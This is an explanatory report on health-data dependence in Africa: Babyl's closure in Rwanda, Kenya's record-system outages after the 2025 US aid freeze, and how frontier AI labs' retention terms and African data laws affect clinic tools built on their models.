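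These results are strong, but the researchers chose two illnesses that clinicians can treat remotely, so the study doesn't show how often a phone consultation misses something that an examination would catch. In 24% of the virtual visits, the actors could not find a Babyl agent at the facility to help with their prescription or test. Real patients may have had this problem more often, because the actors were probably more persistent.

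The paper's independence from Babyl is also open to question. Two clinicians advised on the cases and classed every drug and test as correct, optional or unnecessary. The paper's acknowledgements name a Patric Singa as a member of that group, and CNBC Africa's *Rwanda, Babyl partner to expand healthcare access through mobile phones* (2020) identifies Dr Singa Muhoza Patrick as Babyl's medical director. If they are the same person, as seems likely, someone who had held a senior post at Babyl helped define good care. This would be more worrying if the definitions were unusual, but testing for malaria and withholding antibiotics for a cold are standard practice.

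### How the service ended

Babylon's troubles had little to do with Rwanda. The company joined the New York Stock Exchange in 2021 at a valuation of $3.5 billion and lost $221.4 million in 2022. It lost another $63.2 million in the first quarter of 2023, more than double its loss in the same quarter of 2022 (Healthcare Dive, 2023). According to allAfrica, it had $77.7 million in cash at that point but had reserved $52.1 million of it for a planned sale. In May an investment firm, AlbaCore Capital, agreed to lend up to $34.5 million more while Babylon prepared to leave the stock market and combine with a Swiss company, MindMaze. The exchange delisted Babylon at the end of June.

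The rescue merger collapsed within days, after the American insurer Centene gave notice on 4 August that it would not renew contracts that had brought in nearly half of Babylon's revenue in 2022. On 7 August, staff learned by email that Babylon would begin winding down in Rwanda while it looked for "a new home" for the business. Two of its American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy on 9 August, using the US procedure in which a company closes and its assets are sold.

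Rwanda's health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, met the head of Babyl on the day of that email to draw up a contingency plan, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). The ministry said it was talking to Babyl about keeping the service going, and advised people to go to their nearest health facility for treatment. Babyl's managing director, Shivon Byamukama, was looking for investors who might run the Rwandan business alone or with a partner. She said in a statement, which the newspaper published on 21 August, that patients could still get consultations six days a week.

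The service stopped around 7 September, according to a former employee who spoke anonymously to allAfrica. The company had posted on social media almost daily but stopped after 31 August, which is consistent with that date. The ministry had had about a month to respond. In Britain, by contrast, administrators sold nearly all of Babylon's business to another health company, eMed, before the end of August.

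*Babyl Paradox* (Vota, 2025) overstates the loss when it says that a fifth of Rwanda's population lost access to digital health services "overnight". The fifth includes everyone who had ever registered, and the closure took weeks. But patients who found it hard to spend a morning in a clinic queue because of child-care or work did lose a real alternative, and the actors' visits suggest that it was often better than the clinic.

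### Staff, software and records

Babyl employed 600 to 650 people, including nurses, doctors and software developers. The former employee told allAfrica that they had been out of work since the service stopped. Some of their experience stayed in the country. Irembo, the Rwandan company behind the government's online services portal, took over Babyl's operations in 2023, according to Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues. A paper by Furere, Absolomon and colleagues lists a Patrick Singa Muhoza among Irembo's staff.

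What Irembo took over is less clear. Afrocareers' *5 Job Positions at Irembo* (2025) reproduces adverts from that December for people to build a national telemedicine platform on Babyl's "seven-year legacy". Irembo was looking for an architect to design its technical foundation, which suggests that it had not simply inherited working software. More than two years after the closure, it was still hiring people to replace the service. (Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues give Babyl 25% of outpatient consultations "by 2024", which is hard to square with any of this.)

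The adverts also show that Irembo planned a different approach, running the platform and its AI models on its own premises, connecting them to clinics' records, and keeping tamper-proof logs of the AI's decisions for medical audits.

What happened to the medical records matters most, and it is unclear from public accounts. The 2020 announcement said Babyl would, over time, compile the electronic records of a large part of the population. Neither the ministry nor Babylon seems to have explained publicly who held those records after September 2023, or whether patients could get theirs. Clinics could not reconstruct the records from their own files. Telemedicine ABC says that referrals included notes of the phone consultation, but clinicians who received Babyl's patients told researchers otherwise. One said, "We don't know what the doctor prescribed or why patients were referred."

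### An explanation from before the event

That complaint comes from *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026) by Furere and colleagues. In the areas around 12 health centres, they held 20 focus groups with 160 people and interviewed 32 clinic heads, health workers and Babyl agents. The focus groups included regular users, former users, people who had registered but never called, and people who had never registered.

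Users liked the convenience, the privacy and the chance to speak to a doctor. But registration was confusing, and five of the 12 health centres had no agent to help with it. Everyone over 50 in the focus groups needed that help, although this was only 12 people, too few to give a precise rate. Babyl didn't treat children or chronic diseases such as diabetes. Medicines were sometimes out of stock when patients came to collect them. Heads of health centres were unsure who was accountable when something went wrong.

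Furere and colleagues' data can't establish their conclusion that problems like these contributed to Babyl's closure. They collected the data between October 2022 and January 2023, at least six months before Babylon announced that it was winding down, and they acknowledge that participants did not know the service would end. They also did not examine the company's accounts. Babyl had reached 450 of 510 primary health facilities despite these problems, and the merger and the Centene contracts would have failed in August 2023 even if every clinic in Rwanda had had an agent.

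The paper also says that Babyl halted "for system redesign", while the news reports describe a bankrupt parent company. These accounts may describe different moments, since Babylon's collapse stopped the service and Irembo's redesign came afterwards. Two of the paper's authors work at Irembo and at RSSB, where the halt may well look like a pause. But a ministry that took "redesign" as the cause would draw the wrong lesson and fix the registration menus without examining the next supplier's finances.

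Furere and colleagues also blame dependence on donors, but the known grant looks too small to explain the collapse. In a comment on Vota's article, Mark Mugarura, who appears to have worked at Babyl, instead blames the debt that the parent company took on early. He says the Rwandan business should have been "nurtured to stand alone", and that telemedicine for poor patients is hard to sustain without some better-off customers. His account is one person's recollection, but it fits the timeline better.

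### What might have helped

Babyl did well when actors posing as patients tested its clinical quality, months before it closed. That was about as good a test as any ministry could hope for, but no audit of Babyl's triage would have revealed Babylon's debt. Checking a supplier's finances is a separate job that needs an accountant rather than a doctor or an engineer.

Checking Babylon's finances would not have been difficult. The company was listed in New York, so it had to publish its results every quarter. By early summer 2023, those results showed that its unrestricted cash was less than half of its last quarterly loss. Vota notes that Babylon's managers had expressed doubt about whether it could continue. Asking who its largest customers were would have identified Centene. When Rwanda signed in March 2020, however, Babylon was still a private company, and a check made only at signing would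 have missed everything that happened later. A ten-year agreement needs a review at least every year, and the contract may have to require a private supplier to share its accounts.

A ministry could also require the supplier to report certain events immediately, such as missing a loan payment, losing a major customer, or having less than six months of operating cash left. That might have given Rwanda a few more months to find a buyer. The ministry could also ask for separate accounts for the local business, which would show whether the insurer's payments covered the nurses' wages. The text of Rwanda's agreement does not appear to be public, so it may have included some of these terms.

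Promises to pay compensation are worth much less. In the American bankruptcies, creditors without collateral were to receive nothing, and a ministry suing over a broken contract would usually be one of them. It is safer for the ministry to obtain what it would need while the supplier is still solvent. For records, this means regular copies, in a format other software can read, on a computer the ministry controls. For software, it can mean escrow, where a third party holds the code and releases it to the customer if the supplier fails. Escrow would have been some help with Babyl's booking system if the ministry had people to run it, but a lab is very unlikely to put a frontier model in escrow for a clinic tool.

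The records also need protection because a failed company's data may be one of the few things it has left to sell. The AI companion service Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and 42 American attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026) that adult users' data will go to the winning bidder if the court approves the sale. A contract can state that the supplier does not own patients' records and that nobody may sell them, but a ministry should take legal advice on whether a foreign bankruptcy court would respect those terms.

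If a tool is built on a frontier model, the same checks should cover both the lab and the integrator. The integrator may depend on a single grant, and if the integrator fails, the tool stops working even when the lab is financially sound.

Even with all these terms, somebody would have had to pay more than 600 people once Babylon's money stopped. RSSB was already paying for consultations and could perhaps have kept the call centre open for a few months if the contract had let it take over the staff and the *811# number. Whether it could have afforded to run the centre for longer depends on what a consultation actually cost, which neither Babyl nor RSSB seems to have published.

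## What happened when a donor stopped paying for health data systems?

In January 2025, ministries that relied on American aid had only days to prepare for losing it, whereas Rwanda's health ministry had about a month to prepare for the end of Babyl. President Trump froze aid payments on 20 January, and four days later his government ordered American-funded projects to stop work (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026, *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze*). By the end of February, most projects funded by USAID, the American aid agency, had received termination notices, according to the HIV prevention organisation AVAC (2026). Some of those projects ran computers that held African patients' records, so the freeze became an unplanned test of whether a ministry could keep its data systems running after the organisation supporting them left.

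Kenya is the best-documented case. Its government knew that American support would end one day, but Daniel Mwai, a health adviser to the president, said the transition "was supposed to be gradual" (Kahenda, 2025, *Health hard hit by Trump's radical policies*).

Kenya lost only part of the money. Waivers let some HIV services resume, and figures in amfAR's *Kenya PEPFAR 2025 Data Release* show that PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, spent 21% less in Kenya in 2025 than in 2024, a fall of almost $59 million. Kenya's experience therefore shows how a sudden stop and partial return of funding affect data systems, and a permanent stop could be worse.

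### Which Kenyan systems failed?

Many accounts confuse the two systems that matter most here. KenyaEMR holds individual patients' records, especially those of people in HIV care. The Kenya Health Information System (KHIS) runs on DHIS2 and collects totals, such as how many HIV tests each clinic did last month. If KenyaEMR fails, a nurse can't look up which drugs her patient takes. She can still treat him if KHIS fails, but officials in Nairobi can't track national trends.

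The alarm began with an article in The Standard on 27 March 2025. Maurine Murenga, who runs a Kenyan HIV charity, told the newspaper that some clinics could no longer open patients' records. Staff were asking patients to bring their labelled pill bottles, or sample tablets if they could not read or didn't know the names of their drugs. She feared that some patients would get the wrong treatment.

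The next day, civil society groups wrote to Kenya's data protection commissioner that the health ministry could not "control, process and/or even access" the data in KenyaEMR, and that public facilities across the country had gone back to paper registers. They cited "multiple reports" but did not say how many facilities were affected. The commissioner began investigating whether The Standard's story was true, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Data Protection Office Begins Probe*. She does not seem to have published any findings.

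In an article for the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, Development Gateway, a non-profit that works on government data, explained why KenyaEMR "went dark". Kenya's government managed the system, but a partner organisation funded by USAID operated the server that held it, and the partner had to stop work.

The ministry denied this. In a statement quoted by Etyang (2025, *MoH*), it said the data sat on servers "hosted by the Ministry of Health" and the cuts had "no impact" on access to patients' records. But health officials, especially those working on HIV, told Muchangi (2025, *Duale wants health data moved to local servers*) that in March they had lost "backend" access, which let them analyse the underlying data in new ways. In June they still did not have full access to the systems USAID had supported.

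TechCabal, an African technology publication, reported that the systems ran on infrastructure in the United States. This is compatible with Development Gateway's account, since an American-funded partner in Nairobi could easily rent a server in the US, but it is much harder to reconcile with the ministry's account.

The evidence that KHIS failed is weaker. On 1 April, UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS programme, described it as "down due to the US funding cuts" in *Impact of US funding cuts on HIV programmes in Kenya* (2025). Three days later, UNAIDS cited only "media reports" that KHIS data were inaccessible, under a heading about electronic medical records. Between those dates, the Norwegian team behind DHIS2 reported that every national system running on its software was online, and the only loss it mentioned in Kenya was the medical records. Two commentators make the broadest claim in TechCabal's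 *Africa's digital dependency crisis*, writing that KHIS, KenyaEMR and other platforms all became inaccessible, but they give no evidence from clinics or officials.

The ministry's internal assessment falls between the alarm and the denial. The ministry sent it to President Ruto and his cabinet on 10 March (Jerving, 2025, *Kenyan govt internal memo warns of 'domino effect' of US health cuts*). It reported "maintenance gaps and technology shortages" in KenyaEMR, KHIS and five other platforms, including those for vaccines, blood donations and medical supplies. Most of its warnings were about future problems. Nation.Africa's *How US funding freeze derails Kenya's tracking of disease outbreaks* quotes officials who expected breakdowns, cyber-attacks on systems that no longer got security updates, and more data errors once donors stopped training staff.

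It is reasonably well established that some clinics lost KenyaEMR in March 2025 and worked on paper, and that some officials lacked full access for at least three months. There is no good evidence that KHIS shut down nationally, though its upkeep suffered. Nobody seems to have published how many clinics lost their records, when each got them back, or whether any patient received the wrong drugs as a result.

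The disagreement probably comes partly from different meanings of "access". A nurse opening one patient's file, an analyst querying the whole database and a UNAIDS officer reading national totals use different accounts and sometimes different machines, so one of them can lose access while the other two keep it. The ministry's statement may have been true of some records on some servers, but it was not an adequate answer to officials who could not log in.

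### A gap of Sh140 million

In February 2025, then health minister Deborah Barasa said Kenya needed Sh24.9 billion immediately to replace American funding. allAfrica reported that this included Sh139 million to support KenyaEMR, KHIS and similar systems during the transition. In the ministry's assessment of 10 March, the total gap had grown to Sh30.9 billion, including Sh140 million for information systems.

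Sh140 million was then worth a little over $1 million, less than 0.5% of the gap. The ministry also planned to spend Sh5.84 billion to keep 11,059 frontline health workers whose jobs were at risk. At the same cost per worker, Sh140 million would have paid for about 265 of them.

The figures were published without the period they cover or a list of what they include, so they do not show that a country can run its health data systems for $1 million. They may leave out clinic computers, internet connections and data clerks' wages, which could appear under other headings. The ministry also warned that outside vendors managed some systems Kenya did not fully own, so it might have to pay high licence fees or move to other software and risk losing data.

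Still, the Sh140 million was a small enough sum that money alone doesn't explain the trouble. Even if the treasury had paid on the first day, someone would have had to take over the servers from partners whose staff were under orders to stop work. The government said in February that it planned to cover the wider gap of Sh24.9 billion from its own budget if diplomacy failed. Kahenda reported in June that the government had not yet done so, and it is unclear whether it found the Sh140 million separately.

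Aden Duale, Barasa's successor, told the World Health Assembly in May 2025 that African countries should invest in "secure, locally managed data systems". TechCabal reported a plan to move all seven platforms to servers in Kenya. The plan is odd because the ministry had said in April that its servers already held the HIV data, and it suggests that the critics had been at least partly right. There seems to be no public confirmation that the move is complete.

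### One database went dark and others stayed up

PEPFAR's own central database, DATIM, went offline in late January 2025. It gathered results from American-supported clinics in dozens of countries, mainly so that PEPFAR could manage its programme. AVAC could no longer get the figures, so it estimated those for the last quarter of 2024 from earlier growth. According to KFF's *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data*, the United States later restored the public data platform. But the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, found that PEPFAR published no new data during 2025.

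Honermann and colleagues examined the reports eventually released for 31,628 clinics and community sites. About 17% of these sites were clinics that reported before and after the disruption but missed at least one quarter. These clinics recorded 3.3 million people on HIV treatment in the last quarter of 2024, 163,000 in the first quarter of 2025, and 4 million that summer. Millions of patients can't have stopped treatment and come back that quickly, so most of the fall must be due to missing reports. South Africa, which reports some results only once a year, accounts for about 60% of these clinics, and this may explain part of the fall. PEPFAR's data do not distinguish a true zero from a blank, so anyone looking at the figures in March 2025 could not have told whether a clinic had lost its patients or had no data clerk to report them.

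National systems did much better, according to the people who support them. The HISP Centre at the University of Oslo develops DHIS2 and coordinates a network of independent local groups that help ministries run it. When the cuts came, the centre asked these groups about the state of each country's system. On 3 April, it reported in DHIS2's *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (2025) that all the national systems were still online and local staff were still collecting data, with some disruptions.

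The survey was informal, and the centre did not list the countries, the number of replies or the wording of the questions. The centre also had an interest in the answer, since the article appeals to donors to invest in systems like DHIS2. But ministries call the local groups when a server fails, so those groups were well placed to know whether systems were still online. I would read the evidence differently if the claim were that the systems worked as well as before, because a database can be online while nobody enters anything into it.

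Other surveys from the same months had worse results, partly because they asked different people. In February 2025 the Health Data Collaborative, a group of health agencies and donors, received 79 responses from 37 countries, and respondents described only a third of their systems as fully operational. But 90% worked outside government, so they were mostly describing donors' projects. That summer, Brazier, Duda and colleagues surveyed 76 HIV clinics and programmes in 32 countries for *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* (2026), and 21% reported disruption in managing patients' records. Most of the 76 were urban and belonged to a research network, so small rural clinics may have fared worse.

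Tantum, Anderson and colleagues (2026) visited 34 health facilities in Zambia in April and May 2025 for *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions*. Several workers told them that the internet service USAID paid for had stopped, which made electronic records hard to use. A records clerk at a small rural hospital had lost a Starlink satellite connection, much as clinics in Nigeria's Ondo State lost theirs when an earlier project closed. That hospital's reports could have reached the ministry late even if every national database was still running.

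### Why the national systems lasted

The HISP Centre credits open-source software, local ownership and years of training. Open-source code helps because a ministry pays no licence fee for DHIS2 and nobody can withdraw the version it already runs. But KenyaEMR is built on OpenMRS, which is also open source, and DATIM runs on DHIS2 itself. Both still became unavailable, because other organisations controlled the servers and paid the people who ran them.

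The exceptions within DHIS2 support the same conclusion. In some places, data collection for programmes such as tuberculosis stopped because American projects had paid the local staff. Some countries' core DHIS2 teams depended entirely on American agencies, which sent them home. Countries where work continued used the same software, so the difference was who employed the staff.

Ministries with their own staff could call on local HISP groups for help. Paul Mbaka, a health ministry official in Uganda, told the centre that the ministry used DHIS2 for its own planning while HISP Uganda provided training and backup support. In Sri Lanka, the government pays the full cost of the systems its Family Health Bureau uses for maternal and child health. The centre chose both examples to make its case, but other ministries could copy the arrangements.

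DHIS2 also tolerates interruptions better than KenyaEMR. A clinic can fill in a paper form and have a district office type in the monthly totals, so a week without a connection does little harm, whereas a nurse using KenyaEMR needs the patient's record during the visit. The contrast between the two systems is partly due to this difference, so it overstates how much better the DHIS2 arrangement is. An AI tool that checks a nurse's treatment plan is more like KenyaEMR, and if it relies on the electronic record, it stops working whenever the record does.

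### DHIS2 has donors too

DHIS2 in Kampala depends partly on programmers at the HISP Centre in Oslo, who fix bugs and close security holes for all users. Donors pay for most of that work. The centre's *Strategy Update 2026-2028* puts donor investment since 2010 at almost $130 million, or $8 million to $9 million a year. The centre's funding began to fall in late 2024, before the American freeze, and it cut its core staff by 15%.

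The centre now wants organisations that use DHIS2 to pay a voluntary "shared service fee", and hopes that this and other paid services will cover a quarter of core development costs by 2027. The local groups also have money problems. A 2023 review for two large donors, the Global Fund and Gavi, found that the groups depended on short-term contracts, that their skills varied, and that it was unclear who was accountable to whom.

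If the Oslo team closed, ministries could keep running their national systems because they hold copies of the software. The risk would grow each month without new security fixes, but ministries would have time to act. A clinic tool that calls a frontier model through an API would stop working as soon as the supplier ended access, although an open-weight model might give a ministry more time.

### A year later

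The worst of the outage seems to have passed by 2026. Powell and Badiee (2026) write in *A Year After USAID* that Kenya and Zambia "temporarily lost access" to critical health data systems, but they give no dates. Their report is also not independent confirmation, because Powell works for Development Gateway, which published the original account. Nearly a year after the cuts, the HIV charity Frontline AIDS listed Kenya's medical records platform among the data systems that had been "disrupted or delayed", but did not make clear whether the platform had fully recovered.

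PEPFAR released its official 2025 results on 17 April 2026, but only for the final quarter. Honermann and colleagues could study the rest of the year because someone had put all four quarters online by mistake in January. By the end of the period, most of the clinics that had missed reports were reporting again. Others had stopped reporting altogether. Those clinics had treated about 442,000 people between July and September 2024. Some of these patients probably moved to other clinics, but the data can't show how many.

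Some data may be permanently lost. A senior official at a Kenyan health organisation told Kahenda that American-funded groups had removed data in categories the new administration objected to, and that some of it could not be restored when grants resumed. This is one anonymous account from June 2025. If it is right, whoever pays for a database can also decide what it records.

DHIS2 remains the national health data system in more than 75 countries. However, the HISP Centre's new strategy still relies on the informal survey from early 2025 as evidence that these systems survived the freeze. In it, the Centre acknowledges that cuts to staff and equipment have since threatened the security and availability of countries' data. The Centre also reports that donor-funded systems for tracking medical supplies are collapsing in many countries, though it hopes to offer DHIS2 as part of the replacement.

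The governments of Senegal and Kenya have responded with plans for local hosting. Powell and Badiee support more local control but warn that it can raise costs and reduce capacity. Moving data to a local server is no improvement if nobody backs it up, and staff are harder to secure than servers. A report by Open Data Watch, summarised in DHIS2's *New report highlights urgent need to rebuild and sustain health data systems* (2025), urges governments to create permanent posts for this work and give systems like DHIS2 their own budget lines.

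### Ownership, passwords and wages

When Kenya's ministry signed a health agreement with the United States in December 2025, it again stressed that Kenya kept sole ownership of its data, according to Kinyanjui (2025), in *Health Ministry dispels data breach claims in new Kenya-US health deal*. Ownership gives a ministry a legal claim that is useful in a dispute lasting months, but it does not let a technician in Nairobi log in to a server that a suspended contractor runs.

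To rebuild the system elsewhere if the partner's office is locked, a ministry needs administrator access, meaning an account that can add and remove users, copy the whole database and move it to another machine. Kenyan officials who lost backend access in March 2025 lacked at least part of this. The ministry also needs to use the account to keep recent copies of the database.

But rebuilding takes staff, as well as money for the new server, the internet connection and the security updates. The DHIS2 teams that American agencies sent home may well have had every password they needed, but they had no employer.

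A ministry can check all of this before a crisis. Its lawyers can read the contract, and its budget office can look for the system in the domestic budget. The most revealing check is to ask the ministry's own technician to restore last night's backup on a different machine without the partner's help. The ministry could probably keep the system running through a funding freeze if the restore takes a day, but not if the technician has to get the password from the partner.

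If a tool is built on a frontier model, the integrator will usually hold the account with the lab, including the model's instructions, the logs and the donated credits. A ministry could protect its records by asking for its own administrator account and regular copies of the logs. To keep the tool running after the credits ended, it would also need to pay the lab's bill or have another model ready.

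## Who controls the health data?

A ministry can control access to its own medical records and still send part of their contents abroad each time a nurse asks a frontier model for advice. When a clinic tool is built on a frontier model, copies of the data go to an integrator, a lab and perhaps a cloud company, and the ministry has to find out what each of them does with its copy. This differs from the problem Kenyan officials faced in 2025, when they lost access to patients' records and needed to get the data back.

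### What leaves the clinic

Suppose again that a nurse wants to check her treatment plan for a child with a fever. The electronic record holds the child's name, village, earlier visits and mother's phone number. To check the plan, the model needs the child's age, weight, symptoms and any test result, along with the drug the nurse intends to give. The integrator's code determines which of these fields are sent to the model, so much of the data protection happens before any data reaches a lab.

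Free text is harder to control. A nurse may type "brought by her aunt, the teacher at the primary school", and a program that deletes names will leave that in.

The request then goes to the lab. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI promises to encrypt data in transit and in storage. That protects the text from eavesdroppers but not from the lab, whose computers must decrypt it before the model can use it. Eligible customers can have OpenAI store their data in one of ten countries or regions, none in Africa.

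Choosing where OpenAI stores data doesn't always determine where the model runs. According to OpenAI's technical documentation, the model runs inside the chosen region only if that region is the United States, Europe or, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. If a ministry chose India, OpenAI would store its data there but might process it somewhere else. Customers need OpenAI's approval for any region outside the United States, and regional service adds 10% to the price of newer models.

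The integrator may also buy the model through a cloud company. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that when customers reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, or through the version that Google manages, the cloud company handles the data under its own terms. A ministry official checking a tool that runs on Bedrock would therefore need to read Amazon's terms rather than Anthropic's policy.

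### What the lab keeps

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these can include the nurse's full entry and the model's reply. It may keep them longer if the law requires, as happened in 2025, when an American judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted for several months and covered ordinary API customers, though no African health ministry was a party to the case.

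The integrator's programmers also affect how long OpenAI keeps the data. OpenAI offers several ways to call the same model. One normally stores nothing beyond the abuse log, while another, meant for continuing conversations, stores everything until someone deletes it. A programmer might choose the second because it is convenient, and the nurse would notice no difference.

Anthropic's API documentation says the company does not retain conversations by default, except those with its most capable models. But its *How long do you store my organization's data?* says it deletes conversations within 30 days. A ministry should therefore have the retention period written into a contract. If Anthropic's automated systems flag an exchange as a breach of its usage rules, the company may keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven.

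Both labs offer "zero data retention" to customers they approve, meaning the lab does not store the text after replying. This is the best setting for patients' records, but it has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety checks. OpenAI scans every image for signs of child sexual abuse and keeps suspicious ones for a person to review, even under zero retention. The scan could mistakenly flag a clinic's photograph of a child's rash. In 2021, Google's filters mistakenly flagged photographs that an American father had taken of his son for a doctor, The New York Times later reported.

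The labs can also withdraw zero retention. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its strongest models on every platform that offers them, even for customers who already had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a sensible reason: the company can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests. Customers who objected could stay with Anthropic's other models, whose terms did not change. OpenAI reserves a similar right to end zero retention for particular models and customers, after written notice. If a ministry had told its parliament that the lab keeps no data, that statement could be out of date as soon as the integrator upgraded the model.

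### Who may read it, and who may train on it

OpenAI allows authorised employees to read stored API data for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance. Specialised outside contractors may also have access, according to wording from OpenAI's privacy page captured in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic has tighter rules for the conversations it began keeping in June 2026. No employee can read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after it is flagged. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

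Both labs promise not to train models on business customers' data without permission, and OpenAI has had this rule for its API since March 2023. The account holder gives that permission, and for most clinic tools the account holder will be the integrator. The integrator could opt in through a setting on OpenAI's dashboard without the ministry knowing. OpenAI has also offered some developers free daily usage in return for sharing their API traffic. Nothing public suggests that Horizon1000 works this way, but a ministry that accepts donated usage should ask whether it depends on sharing data, and its agreement with the integrator should forbid opting in.

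### What a ministry can check

A ministry technician can check the first part of the data's route herself. She enters an invented patient's details on a test machine and reads the request that the integrator's software produces. The request shows which fields are being sent, the regional address they are going to and, for some kinds of call, whether to store the reply. With an administrator's login to the integrator's account, she can also check the retention setting and whether the account has opted in to having its data used for training. These checks would probably take an ordinary software developer a few days, and they need repeating whenever the integrator changes the tool.

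An official in Kigali cannot see whether the lab deleted a log on the thirtieth day, or who read it before then. Checking whether the lab trained a model on the records is almost as hard. She could put an odd invented phrase in the test records and ask later models to complete it, but a model that fails to reproduce the phrase may still have been trained on it.

For these matters, the ministry depends on the contract and on auditors it did not hire. OpenAI points to SOC 2 Type 2 reports, in which an independent auditor tests over several months whether a company's security controls work. These reports are decent evidence that OpenAI restricts access in general, but they don't show what happened to a particular ministry's patient notes. Anthropic offers eligible customers a record of its staff's access to their data and the option of holding their own encryption keys. A ministry should ask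 for both if it has someone who can manage the keys.

### Controller and processor

Data protection law generally divides these organisations into controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and is accountable to patients and the regulator for those decisions. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. For the nurse's tool, the ministry or the clinic would normally be the controller, the integrator its processor, and the lab a further processor working for the integrator.

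These roles depend on what each organisation does, whatever the contract calls it. An integrator that reuses Rwandan consultations to build a product for Nigeria has chosen its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use. A lab that keeps consultations to look for misuse of its model is arguably a controller for that use too, since no ministry asked it to keep them, although the labs describe themselves as processors.

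The labs' health contracts place much of the responsibility on the customer. They are based on HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, which doesn't generally apply to a public clinic in Rwanda. Neither lab seems to have said whether its African programmes use these contracts, but the contracts are still a useful guide to what a lab is willing to sign.

A November 2024 version of OpenAI's health contract requires the customer to test the service for accuracy, obtain any required patient consent, and ensure that only people with the necessary training and licences use the model's output in health care. The last requirement is hard to reconcile with Bill Gates's description of patients talking to an AI application before they reach the clinic. For the API, the contract covers only accounts that OpenAI has approved for reduced logging (OpenAI, 2026), so an integrator using an ordinary account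 would not be covered.

The contract caps OpenAI's total liability at $1 million or three times what the customer paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. An integrator running on donated credits has paid little or nothing, so the cap would be $1 million. If one integrator served all of Horizon1000's 1,000 planned clinics, the cap would come to $1,000 a clinic.

OpenAI also agrees to give the American health secretary access to its records on the use of patients' data. The contract doesn't give health ministers in other countries this right, so they would have to negotiate for it.

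Anthropic's HIPAA arrangement does not cover Claude Code, which Rwanda's government developers are receiving. If a developer pasted real patients' records into Claude Code to fix a bug, the protections Anthropic designed for health data would not apply.

### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose a rural health centre serves 20,000 people in 20 villages of similar size, with 30 births a year for every 1,000 people. That makes 600 births a year, or 50 a month, and about 25 of those babies are girls. A record of a girl aged 14 months could therefore describe any of about 25 children. If it also gives her village, it fits only about one. A neighbour who saw the record would know whose diagnosis it was, even without her name.

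In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used American census data to estimate that a five-digit postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of the population.

Totals are much safer than individual records, but small ones can still identify people. If a clinic reports one positive HIV test in a month among women aged 45 to 49, anyone who saw a woman of that age leave the testing room in tears can guess that the result was hers. To prevent this, statisticians usually hide counts below a threshold such as five or ten.

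A lab has little reason to try to identify a Rwandan toddler, so the greater danger is that someone else obtains the data, through a breach or a legal demand, and matches it with what they already know. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, cites a recent case in which health data on some 500,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British research project, appeared for sale on the Chinese website Alibaba. It also cites research from Africa showing that exposure of a condition such as a sexually transmitted disease can lead to discrimination and violence. The simplest protection is for the nurse's tool to send only what is needed to check a dose, such as the girl's weight, and leave out details such as her village.

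### The law in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda

All three countries have general data protection laws that give health data special protection, restrict transfers abroad and name a regulator.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 allows sensitive data to go abroad for processing only with the person's consent and confirmed safeguards. Regulations from 2021 also require anyone who processes data to provide primary or secondary health care to do so on a server in Kenya or keep at least one working copy there. A clinic tool could satisfy the second rule by keeping its records in Nairobi and sending only extracts to the model. Meaningful consent is harder to get, because a mother with a sick child is unlikely to refuse, or to know what she has agreed to. The Data Commissioner can audit companies and order changes, but the 2019 Act caps her fines at 5 million shillings (a little under $40,000) or 1% of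 annual turnover, whichever is lower. Even the maximum fine would be negligible for a frontier lab.

Under Rwanda's 2021 data protection law, companies must store personal data in the country unless the National Cyber Security Authority, which is also the data protection regulator, authorises storage elsewhere. Fines under the law can reach 1% of a company's worldwide turnover, which is enough to matter to a lab. Uganda's 2019 Act permits processing abroad if the other country protects data at least as well as Uganda does, or if the person whose data is processed consents. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a Ugandan clinic using an American lab would probably have to rely on patients' consent. Uganda's regulator, the Personal Data Protection Office, is part of the government's IT agency.

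Authorities in Uganda, Kenya and Rwanda have all acted against large technology or telecoms companies, though not over health data. In July 2025 Uganda's data protection office ruled that Google had broken the rules on registration and on transferring data abroad, and gave it 30 days to register. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the companies behind Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's irises, to delete the biometric data they had collected from Kenyans. Rwanda's telecoms regulator fined MTN Rwanda about $8.5 million in 2017 for running services from computers outside the country, in breach of its licence. That fine predates Rwanda's data protection law, and published penalties under the law are hard to find.

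The record on health is thinner. Kenya's 2025 inquiry into KenyaEMR has produced no known findings, and none of the three regulators seems to have ruled on sending patients' data to a frontier model. The regulators also belong to governments that want these partnerships. In December 2026 a Kenyan court struck down an agreement to share health data with the United States. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner then joined the Attorney General in asking the court to suspend the ruling for 30 days, according to *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026) by KELIN, a Kenyan legal organisation. The Office may have had a good practical reason, such as keeping HIV clinics funded, but ministries and patients should not count on the regulator to oppose a deal the government has signed.

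### Bargaining with the United States

By the end of October 2026 the United States had signed 36 bilateral health agreements, 25 of them with African countries, according to *Court declares Kenya US health funding deal unconstitutional* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. These agreements replace much of the aid USAID used to provide. Governments receive American money, promise to spend more of their own and, in most of the agreements that have become public, give the United States access to health data. The agreements are the best recent evidence of what an African health ministry can obtain when a much richer partner wants its data.

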